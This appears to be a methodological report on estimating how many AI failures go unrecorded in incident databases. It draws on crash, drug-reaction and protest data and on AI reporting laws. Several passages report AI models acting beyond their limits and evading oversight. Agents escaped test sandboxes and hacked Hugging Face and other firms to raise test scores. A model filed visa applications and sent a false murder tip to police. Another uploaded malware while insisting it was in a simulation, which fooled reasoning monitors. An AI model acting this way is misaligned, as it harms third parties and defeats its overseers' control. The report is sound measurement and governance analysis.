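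The thresholds have changed as well. A 2023 amendment introduced five-day reports for less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023). Under another amendment, in effect since June 2025, a minor crash of an automated vehicle is reportable only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). If a human driver scrapes a stationary robotaxi, causing $500 of damage, the company no longer has to report it. NHTSA made the change because such reports rarely helped its investigations. On 28 April 2026, California followed with new rules that align its collision reports with the federal ones (California DMV, *AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

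A threshold change like this can alter the estimated reporting probability even if journalists behave as before. Suppose 100 collisions a year meet the old threshold and 7 of them reach the AIID, so the estimate is 7%. If a new threshold excludes 30 minor scrapes, none of which the AIID had recorded, the estimate rises to 10%.

Duplicates have a large effect too. Companies file updates, and two companies may report the same crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cleaned the federal files on automated driving systems from 2021 to 2026:

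| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| All filings | 3,773 |
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| Keep cases where the system was verifiably engaged | 3,253 |
| Keep crashes on public roads | 3,031 |
| Merge reports of the same crash | 2,668 |
| Remove others that the narrative shows to be out of scope | 2,450 |

Counting every filing as a crash would overstate the number of relevant crashes by 54% and so understate the share that reached the AIID.

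The AIID's estimated reporting probability also depends on which fuller record it is compared with. Jang estimated that 28% of 828 federally reported crashes between 2021 and 2024 were clearly of a kind that people would normally report to the police, or 36% including doubtful cases. If the AIID contained only crashes of that kind, this estimate would be about three times as high against police records as against the federal reports. However, Goodall (2024) points out in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* that police records don't show whether a driving system was on at the time.

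Towing can be a poor sign of crash severity in these files. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Automated vehicles are usually the stationary ones that get hit, so damage alone should produce the opposite pattern. Jang explains the difference by noting that fleet operators tow any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage.

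The written descriptions are incomplete too. The form named a police agency for 512 crashes. In 237 of these, the company's narrative didn't mention the police, and the language model Jang used to read the narratives classified the crash as not serious enough for a police report. An analyst who estimated severity from the text alone would make the same mistake.

Companies also can't report crashes they don't know about. Robotaxis have many sensors and send data back to their operators, but private owners drive most cars with Level 2 systems, and some of those cars transmit very little. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) criticises the 2025 order for doing little about under-reporting by companies. A company's own figures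 can also need correction. Goodall reports that Tesla revised its published crash rates in January 2023 after finding that it had counted some events twice and included some that didn't meet its threshold. The rate with its Autopilot system on changed by between −11% and +13%, depending on the quarter.

Mandatory reports partly depend on the press, too. Under the federal order, a company has "notice" of a crash if it learns of it from any source, including the media, and NHTSA checks news stories for crashes that companies should have reported. A newspaper article can therefore put a crash into both the AIID and the federal files. This would make the AIID's coverage look more complete than it is, especially for Level 2 systems, where the manufacturer may have no other way of learning of a crash.

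Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that crash reports of this kind can't rank companies by safety, because companies drive different distances in different conditions. To measure reporting probability, though, we need a list of crashes that depends little on publicity, not the distances driven. For robotaxis, the mandatory reports are reasonably close to such a list.

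### Adverse drug reactions

Doctors in many countries report suspected drug side effects to a national or regional authority. Like an AI incident database, this system, called spontaneous reporting, depends on someone noticing a harm, attributing it to the drug or AI system, and reporting it. But a side effect can also leave traces in hospital and medical records, which most AI failures don't, so researchers can search for cases without relying on these reports.

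In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for adverse reactions, for example by monitoring patients. For each study, they calculated the percentage of those reactions that had never reached a spontaneous reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

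Severity helped in some settings but not in others:

| Reactions studied | Median share unreported |
|---|---|
| General practice, all reactions | 95% |
| General practice, more serious reactions | 80% |
| Hospitals, more serious reactions | 95% |
| Specific serious reactions to specific drugs | 85% |

In general practice, serious drug reactions were about four times as likely to be reported as reactions overall (20% against 5%). In hospitals, only 5% of serious reactions were reported. Both figures for serious reactions come from only five studies each, and the studies used different methods, so the contrast may be partly due to how researchers looked for cases. Even so, the hospital figure is a reason to doubt that severe AI failures are almost fully reported, because serious reactions in hospitals happen in front of trained staff who have an official channel for reporting them.

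The true shares may have been even lower, because an intensive search can miss reactions, particularly those that look like symptoms of the disease, and doctors probably report few of the reactions that a dedicated research team overlooks.

### Protests

Research on protests is a closer parallel to AI incident databases because it measures press coverage directly. Sociologists often count protests using newspaper reports, while police keep separate records for their own purposes.

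McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996), in *Images of Protest*, used police records of demonstrations in Washington, DC, where organisers generally needed a permit. They looked for each demonstration in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the news programmes of three national television networks. These outlets covered about 13% of roughly 1,200 demonstrations in 1982 and about 7% of roughly 1,900 in 1991.

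The number of demonstrations therefore rose by about half, while the number that made the news fell from around 160 to around 130. A researcher with only the news reports would have concluded that protest was declining.

The two main influences on coverage were a protest's size and whether it concerned an issue already prominent in the news, which is a form of salience. Size plays roughly the same role as severity does for AI incidents, since a march of 100,000 people is hard to ignore. The issue's prominence affected television coverage more than newspaper coverage.

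Permit records are also incomplete, because they leave out spontaneous protests, and they may include some planned events that drew almost nobody. The fall from 13% to 7% could also partly reflect a larger share of small demonstrations, rather than less interest from journalists in demonstrations of a given size. As with AI failures, the average reporting probability depends on the mix of events.

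Hug and Wisler (1998), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Social Movement Research*, tried to measure and correct for missing coverage. They adapted methods for selection bias from other fields and illustrated them with police and newspaper data on protests in Switzerland. The police archives included protests that had received no newspaper coverage. By comparing covered and uncovered protests, an analyst can estimate how size, violence or subject affects the chance of coverage and use the result to correct an analysis of newspaper data.

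Correcting AI incident counts would require something very similar. But an analyst who only wanted to count protests could use the police archive itself if it were complete. The newspaper correction is useful when police records cover only some cities or years, and the analyst assumes that newspapers reported protests similarly in the others.

### Armed conflict

Location can matter as well. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared media-based data on violent events in Afghanistan with the US military's records. The military's records didn't depend on a journalist hearing about an attack, although troops would also have missed some violence where they weren't present.

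Events in areas with mobile-phone coverage were more likely to appear in the media-based data. This is a problem for research into whether mobile phones increase violence by helping armed groups organise. Phones also help witnesses contact journalists, so reported violence could increase because of better reporting alone.

Severity offers a way to check. Journalists are likely to hear about an attack that kills dozens of people even if nobody nearby has a phone signal, so phone coverage should affect reports of severe events less than reports of minor ones. In an invented example, two provinces each have 80 minor attacks and 20 severe ones:

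| | With phone coverage | Without phone coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Minor attacks reported | 40 (50%) | 16 (20%) |
| Severe attacks reported | 18 (90%) | 16 (80%) |
| All attacks reported | 58 | 32 |

The province with phones seems 81% more violent if we count all reported attacks, but only about 13% more violent if we count only severe ones. The smaller gap for severe attacks suggests a difference in reporting. Weidmann proposed a diagnostic test based on this idea.

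The same test could be useful for AI incidents. If a country with a large English-language press has ten times as many recorded mild incidents as another country but only twice as many severe ones, the press is a plausible reason for much of the gap. The test isn't conclusive, because the first country might use AI in ways that produce more mild failures.

### Whether a reporting curve carries over

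Even if we measured how reporting varies with severity in one of these fields, we clearly couldn't apply that field's overall reporting rate to AI. In the drug studies, the middle half of the estimates of that rate runs from 2% to 18%, so 100 reports could mean anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions, even though every study concerned the same kind of harm and the same kind of reporting system.

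The Washington demonstrations can be used to test whether a coverage rate measured in one year holds in another. An analyst who measured the 13% coverage in 1982 and applied it to the roughly 130 demonstrations that made the news in 1991 would have estimated about 1,000 demonstrations, when there were about 1,900. The city, the news outlets and the type of event were the same, and only nine years had passed. A curve that also took size and subject into account might have done better, but the analyst would have needed newer police records to check. Press interest in AI has probably changed more since 2016 than press interest in demonstrations did over those nine years.

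How much reporting rises with severity doesn't transfer reliably between settings either. An analyst who assumed that serious reactions had the same fourfold reporting advantage in hospitals as in general practice would expect 20% of them to be reported in hospitals, but the median was 5%. The analyst's estimate of serious reactions would be a quarter of the true number.

A change in official rules can suddenly make a reporting curve invalid. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) reviews research on under-reported collisions with deer and moose. In one study, researchers deleted records at random, and their conclusions about where collisions happen held until about 70% of the records were missing. In North Dakota, however, a policy change cut the number of reported collisions so much that too few remained for a useful analysis. A reporting probability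 from before the change would have been useless afterwards, and most states have no carcass counts to measure a new one.

Fuller records from other fields can help an analyst of AI incidents decide which variables belong in the reporting part of a selection model. In some cases they also indicate the likely direction of a variable's effect, but not its size. Larger or more severe events usually had a better chance of being reported, although hospital reporting of drug reactions suggests this doesn't always hold. Topical events were more likely to be reported than equally large ones on neglected subjects, and events in well-connected places were more likely to be reported than those in remote ones.

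A measured curve is easiest to defend when applied to cases similar to those it was measured on. If an analyst matched California's robotaxi collisions to the AIID, the resulting curve might reasonably apply to robotaxis in Arizona in the same year, provided that the same companies operated there and the press paid similar attention. Before applying it, the analyst could estimate the curve from half of the California collisions and test how well it predicts which of the others reached the AIID.

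The same curve would be of little use for chatbots, because harmful conversations mostly stay private. Researchers would need a separate sample of conversations, perhaps from AI companies' internal logs, to measure how often such failures reach a database.

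## Which of the needed records exist for AI

Companies must report many crashes of driverless cars even if no newspaper covers them. Most other AI failures leave a record only inside a company or hospital, if they leave one at all. The table lists the outside information each correction method needs and shows whether researchers can get it for six kinds of AI.

| Method | Information needed | Driverless cars | Chatbots | AI agents | Medical AI | Hiring | Deepfakes |
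|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a number of failures into a rate | Exposure | Yes | Partly | Tests only | No | No | No |
| Inverse probability weighting and selection models for counts | Reporting probability by severity and salience | Obtainable from crash reports | Private logs | Private logs | Private records | Private records | No |
| Registry-based correction | A nearly complete list of failures | Yes, for reportable crashes | No | No | No | No | No |
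| Extrapolation from severe failures | A severity above which almost nothing goes unreported | Deaths, but there are few | No | No | No | No | No |
| Capture-recapture | Lists that miss failures for different reasons | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Trim-and-fill and other funnel-plot methods | A standard error for each incident | No | No | No | No | No | No |

"Private" means that a company, hospital or employer may well hold useful records but outsiders can't normally see them.

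### Exposure

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls the lack of exposure figures the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. He thinks driverless cars largely avoid this problem because regulators can observe miles driven, vehicles in operation and hours of automated driving.

Medical AI is his hardest case. Hospitals already track harm to patients, but nobody has settled what to divide it by. Santoro discusses three candidates:

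| Denominator | What it includes | Whether hospitals can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Every prediction, risk score or flag, even if no clinician sees it | Current systems can't trace which output contributed to a patient's outcome |
| AI-assisted decisions | Every recommendation to which a clinician responds | Only with better logging, since most health records don't mark these decisions |
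| Patient encounters | Every encounter in which an AI system is active | Approximately, from existing data |

The rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 encounters a year that involve AI, the systems produce 200 outputs per encounter, and clinicians respond to four of them. If 20 patients come to harm, the rate is one per 100,000 outputs, one per 2,000 decisions or one per 500 encounters. If a software update then doubled the number of background outputs, the rate per output would roughly halve, even though patients were no safer.

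Even an accurate rate of harm per decision wouldn't show that the AI caused the harm. Santoro points out that showing this requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care. He also wants exposure broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. A correction for unreported failures would need the same breakdown if, say, uninsured patients' complaints were less likely to reach a reporter. US federal rules on medical AI don't provide any of this information. They require companies and hospitals to describe training data and how they manage bias, and a pending proposal would weaken those requirements.

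Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That is a count of employers, but calculating a failure rate requires the number of hiring decisions that AI shaped. Employers don't have to disclose when AI takes part in screening, vendors don't report volumes, and no regulator counts automated decisions. For deepfakes, people haven't agreed whether to count files generated, people who saw them, or situations in which a fake could do harm.

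Chatbot companies know how many conversations they host but publish few figures relevant to a particular kind of failure. OpenAI's figures on conversations about self-harm are an exception.

The best published denominators for AI agents come from tests. *Scoop* (Mills 2026), an article on the news site Axios, cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox (a closed test environment) in 1.5% of certain test runs. Anthropic had designed the tasks in those runs so that the model couldn't solve them without escaping. Multiplying 1.5% by the number of tasks customers give the model would therefore probably greatly overstate the number of real escapes.

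### What companies must report

A reporting law could produce a list of failures that doesn't depend on publicity, as California's collision rules did. The newer AI rules differ in what they cover, and most of the reports are confidential.

| Rule | What companies must report | Recipient | Whether outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | EU AI Office | No |
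| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | No |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities | Not the individual reports |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same incidents, within 72 hours | State authorities | No reports exist yet |
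| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Nearly the same incidents, within 72 hours | State authorities | No reports exist yet |
| White House demand of October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models", immediately | Federal government and those affected | Only what companies publish |

The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems would have the widest coverage, but it hasn't started. Santoro, writing in April 2026, expected it to start that August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that on 24 July the EU published a regulation amending the AI Act. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act. For AI built into products, the trade association Leaseurope gives the date as 2 August 2028. Hiring software is on the annex's list, while AI in medical devices generally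 counts as part of a product. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it should begin on the same dates. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, some providers will have to report to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models already applies, and a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, became an early test of it. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, hundreds of its agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But they doubt that OpenAI had to report the breach. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical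 infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property, and the breach arguably involved none of these. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, probably because of the definition in SB 53. Under that definition, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Most of the other grounds involve catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of agents can break into a company without meeting any of these conditions. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout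 so far has clearly met it.

A high reporting threshold may suit an emergency service, but it makes the reports almost useless for estimating how many mild failures go unreported. If California received no reports in a year, the true number of breakouts could be 5 or 5,000. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. These laws also cover only developers of the most advanced models, so the reports will not include failures of a hospital's AI scribe that runs on an older model.

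The White House made the broadest demand. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model had also sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. The next day the administration's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". But its statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). In December the administration's separate agreement with AI companies was still nonbinding, though they had agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside auditors (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

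Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October that comes closer to what a correction needs. Its central term, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident can qualify even if it harms no outsiders, so the term includes many failures that no journalist would hear about. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for reporting both to the agencies. It excludes cases where an attacker manipulates the agent, so these reports would still have to be kept separate from those in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which accepts deliberate misuse.

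Even a strict law can't make a company report a failure it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's model sent the false murder tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A 72-hour limit that starts at discovery would have removed only the last part of that delay. Companies may also delay reporting failures they know about. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Google disclosed only after a newspaper asked, nearly two months later, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

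Confidential reports could still help with a correction. A regulator could check whether each reported incident appears in the public databases and publish only the share that does, without naming any company. None of the rules in the table clearly calls for this comparison.

### What company logs can supply

AI companies keep transcripts of what their models do and can search them for failures that nobody outside the company noticed. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the search covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents.

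In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that the search had left out some runs with internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

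These searches don't give a stable failure rate. Six affected runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The four incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because Anthropic added transcripts in which a model may have had no opportunity to break into anything.

These figures don't give a reporting probability either, because 481 million is the number of transcripts, not the number of failures. The fact that all four incidents are now public doesn't show that the reporting probability is 100%, because they are public as a result of Anthropic looking for them and announcing them. A similar failure at a company that never searched its logs would be much less likely to reach the AIID.

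The search also had a severity threshold. In October, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) described Anthropic's report on four milder kinds of unintended action, including submitting forms without permission and getting around limits to reach restricted data. Anthropic judged their impact to be minimal, and a search that found every break-in could still omit all of them.

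In September, Mills reported, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Around the same time, OpenAI publicly disclosed six more incidents (CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

The reporting probability can't be found by dividing the six disclosures by the 30,000 episodes, which would give 0.02%, because many of the episodes wouldn't qualify for an incident database even if they were public. Most aren't known to have caused harm. They include failed attempts, and some come from tests in which researchers were trying to provoke misbehaviour. The episodes also involve more than one company, while the six disclosures came only from OpenAI. To calculate a reporting probability, someone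 would have to go through the episodes, keep those that meet a database's definition of an incident, and check how many are in the database.

### Incidents in company filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks and events, but two studies from 2026 show that they rarely disclose AI failures. If they disclosed them regularly, their filings would provide another list to compare with the databases.

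Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, began with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026. They linked 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies and read the companies' filings for the 12 months after each incident. The filings specifically mentioned only 4 of the 307 incidents, or 1.3% (95% interval 0.4% to 3.3%). Companies disclosed a legal consequence of another 3 without identifying the incident. Filings for 278 of the incidents contained general warnings about AI, but the warning matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases.

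Severity seemed to have little effect on disclosure. Filings disclosed 2 of the 42 most severe incidents in either of these ways and 5 of the other 265, though these numbers are too small to rule out a real difference. The disclosed incidents mostly had large financial effects or led to formal legal action. General Motors reported costs of about $478 million at Cruise, and Zillow reported about $304 million.

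Allmendinger and colleagues, who found that companies had reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents, also checked whether filings mentioned the type of risk involved. For half of the incidents, the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next periodic filing. Filings covered the risk type of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a harm that costs the company nothing may never meet that standard.

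Both studies measure the chance that an incident already in a database also appears in a filing. A correction needs the chance that a failure appears in the database, which these studies can't provide because they started from database entries. For example, if four of the AI failures described in company filings were in the AIID, the AIID would contain 80% of those failures if there were five in total, but only 1% if there were 400. Measuring this share would require reading the filings first and then searching the AIID for the failures they describe.

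Even then, the result would apply only to failures that matter to investors, which are probably more newsworthy than most. Filings also cover only companies that file with the US regulator. By Allmendinger and colleagues' count, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents in their full dataset involved no such company.

### Designing a validation sample

A validation sample is a set of failures that researchers find without relying on publicity. It measures what share of them the database caught. For the false lines that AI scribes put into medical notes, a study could work like this:

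1. Define the failure and the period, for example any invented symptom, drug or diagnosis in notes from 2026.
2. Choose appointments at random from every clinic that uses the software, rather than starting with complaints.
3. Have reviewers compare recordings of the appointments with the notes, without knowing which errors became public.
4. Record the severity and salience of each error.
5. Search the database for each one, after waiting long enough for late entries. A wait of a few months would be too short, since database dates often trail the harm by more than a year.

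Suppose the reviewers find 200 failures and the database contains 3 of them. The estimated reporting probability is 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%, so each reported failure represents about 67 failures, with a range of roughly 23 to 320. If the database holds 50 reports of such failures, the estimated total is about 3,300, with a plausible range of about 1,200 to 16,000. That range would be wider if it also accounted for chance variation in the 50 reports.

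The width of this range depends mainly on the number of matches, not on the number of failures reviewers find. The study would need around ten matches to estimate the multiplier to within about a factor of two. At a reporting probability of 1.5%, reviewers would have to find nearly 700 failures to get ten matches. If one appointment in 50 produced a false line, they would have to check about 33,000 appointments.

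A single average can also be misleading. If 190 of the 200 failures were mild and 10 were severe, and all 3 matches were severe, the reporting probability for severe failures would be 30%, with an interval of 7% to 65%. Fifty severe reports would then imply about 170 severe failures, whereas the overall probability of 1.5% would imply about 3,300. A better design would oversample severe failures and then weight the results to restore their true share.

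None of the 190 mild failures matched, but their reporting probability may still be above zero. Under the statistical rule of three, if something happens in none of *n* independent cases, its probability is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. If the probability were 3 ÷ *n*, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For 190 failures the limit is about 1.6%, so each mild report represents at least 63 failures, with no upper limit on the number.

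For failures that almost never become public, a study may only be able to put an upper limit on the reporting probability, using the rule of three. If about one failure in a million is reported, as may be the case for chatbots and self-harm, a sample of 200 harmful conversations would almost certainly contain no matches, which would show only that the reporting probability is below 1.5%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million harmful conversations without a match.

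The same rule applies when failures themselves are rare. If reviewers check 10,000 agent runs and find no break-ins, the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided they would have recognised every break-in. If they would have recognised only half, the limit doubles to about 6 in 10,000.

### Detectors that make mistakes

People can't read millions of transcripts, so a large study would need software to find the failures, and the software's errors would affect the estimate. Suppose 100,000 conversations contain 200 failures, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It would flag 180 real failures and 998 harmless conversations, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

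If the database contains 3 of the 180 real failures, the reporting probability is 1.7%, so each report should be counted as about 60 failures. An analyst who treated all 1,178 flagged conversations as failures would calculate a probability of 0.25% and count each report as about 390. Human reviewers can correct this error by checking which flagged conversations are real failures.

An analyst who only wants the failure rate can adjust for the detector's errors without reviewing every flag:

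failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (1.178% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.2%, which is correct. But when failures are rare, the formula is extremely sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the analyst assumed a rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall from 200 failures to about 88, and at 1.2% it would be negative.

Failures that the detector misses are harder to deal with. If it misses them at random, the estimated reporting probability is still right on average, because the counts of matched and unmatched failures fall in the same proportion. The estimate is too high if the detector tends to miss mild failures that also go unreported, and too low if it tends to miss newsworthy ones.

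Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have caught all of its incidents except the one it considered most concerning, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true.

Anthropic's wider search identified the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but limited evidence of how well it detects failures. Even if each incident was an independent test, four successes out of four are compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%. Researchers could learn more by planting artificial failures in the logs, or by reviewing a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the initial scan didn't flag. If they checked 3,000 of those and found no failures, the rule of three would imply that fewer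 than 1 in 1,000 contain one, but there could still be up to about 470,000 missed failures. To lower that limit to 100 missed failures, they would have to check about 14 million transcripts and find none.

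## Trends, comparisons and bounds when the reporting probability is unknown

For most kinds of AI failure, nobody has collected a validation sample, so the reporting probability is unknown and we can't estimate how many failures occurred. We may still be able to tell whether failures are becoming more common, or to put bounds on their number.

### Comparing two periods

Expected reports are the product of exposure, failure rate and reporting probability, so dividing one year's figures by an earlier year's gives

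change in failure rate = change in reports ÷ (change in exposure × change in reporting probability)

Each change is the later value divided by the earlier one. Suppose reports double while use triples. If the reporting probability stayed the same, the failure rate fell to 2 ÷ 3, about 67% of its earlier level. This holds whether the database records one failure in ten or one in a million. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals for this reason, since a stable bias cancels as long as the measurement method stays the same.

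Changes in the reporting probability don't cancel, and they can't be detected from the reports alone. The formula can also be used to compare two companies in the same year, but only if both companies' failures are equally likely to reach the database, which is rarely plausible if one company is famous.

Driverless cars are a favourable case because US law requires companies to report many of their crashes. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 federal reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reports rose 1.9-fold while miles rose 3.3-fold, so the rate fell 42%, from about 9.4 to 5.5 reports per million miles.

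The mileage in this estimate is less reliable than the crash count. Industry mileage totals stop in May 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from Waymo's announcements, assuming that Waymo's share of all miles was midway between two estimates, 49% and 68%. If reporting was stable, the crash rate fell by about 54% with a share of 49% and by about 21% with a share of 68%.

### Chatbots and self-harm

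Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbots and self-harm, which don't use incident reports, offer a rough check on whether reporting was stable. By those estimates, harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.67 from 2024 to 2025, while exposure, the number of conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, rose by a factor of 3. Harm per conversation therefore fell to 1.67 ÷ 3, or 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

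Mengesha and colleagues used two sets of OpenAI's published figures in this estimate. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to all US chatbot users, whose number they put at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Based on OpenAI's comparison of how often its models responded badly in such conversations, they assumed that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

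The number of users affects both harm and exposure, so it mostly cancels when we divide one by the other. The fall in the failure rate from 60% to 33% comes almost entirely from the three percentages for bad responses. These percentages are rough because OpenAI tested its models on especially challenging conversations, gave some results only in charts or relative terms, and published nothing on models older than GPT-4o. If the tests overstated bad responses by the same factor for every model, the 44% fall would still be correct. But if the true percentage of bad responses in 2024 was 30% and the later figures were right, the failure rate rose slightly.

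Mengesha and colleagues represent uncertainty by assuming that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation gives 59% weight to harm per conversation falling while exposure rises, 10% to both rising, and 32% to no clear answer. It treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though both estimates use the same user numbers. The main source of uncertainty is how often the chatbots responded badly.

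If reporting had been stable, with the AIID recording a constant share of these conversations, its 2 matching entries in 2024 would have become 3 or 4 in 2025, but it had 12. The table divides each change by the threefold rise in exposure, as an analyst who assumed stable reporting would.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Change in apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.67 | ×0.56 |
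| All matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | ×6 | ×2 |
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 | ×3 | ×1 |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor (AIM) | 1 | 3 | ×3 | ×1 |

The failure rate nearly halved, doubled or stayed the same, depending on the row. The 12 AIID entries for 2025 include three safety tests, in which researchers provoked the bad responses, and three articles about a general pattern. Reports per harmful conversation rose by a factor of 3.6 if all entries are counted, and by 1.8 if only individual cases are. Chance could easily explain the smaller increase, because even with an unchanged reporting probability, 6 or more of the 8 cases would fall in 2025 about 37% of the time.

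The two sources also count different things. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, while the AIID's individual cases involve a suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and models tend to respond worse as a conversation grows longer. Typical responses could therefore improve while deaths per user stayed the same, and the ratio of AIID cases to bad responses would then rise even if reporting didn't change.

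We can't conclude from these numbers that the reporting probability rose, but they don't support assuming it was stable either. Mengesha and colleagues' own procedure for reading a trend from database entries requires abstaining if either year has fewer than three matches, as 2024 does here.

### Adjusting for delay and attention

If the reporting probability changes, an analyst can try to measure what causes the change and remove its effect. Abraham and colleagues did this for 296 deepfake incidents that the AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025.

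They first corrected for reporting delay, because counts for the latest months are always too low. Since 2021, half of deepfake incidents have been reported within about a day and 97.7% within four months, so only the last four months needed correcting. If a fifth of a month's incidents have usually been reported by this point, 3 recorded incidents become 15. They capped the multiplier at five. This correction adds incidents that will be reported late, but not those that will never be reported.

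They then fitted a regression for the number of incidents in each month:

log(expected incidents) = constant + β₁ × time + β₂ × time² + β₃ × searches + log(exposure)

Searches are the Google searches for "deepfake" mentioned earlier. The exposure index counts the stars, or bookmarks, that GitHub users had given to the eight deepfake programs, with each star losing half its weight every two years. Expected incidents double when exposure doubles, because exposure enters the model as a logarithm with no coefficient.

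The estimate of β₃ was 0.633, so incidents were 1.88 times as common when searches were one standard deviation higher, with time and exposure held constant. The standard error implies a wide 95% interval for this ratio, from about 0.85 to 4.2, so the data are compatible with attention having no effect. The adjusted risk for each month is the logarithm of the ratio of actual incidents to those the regression predicts.

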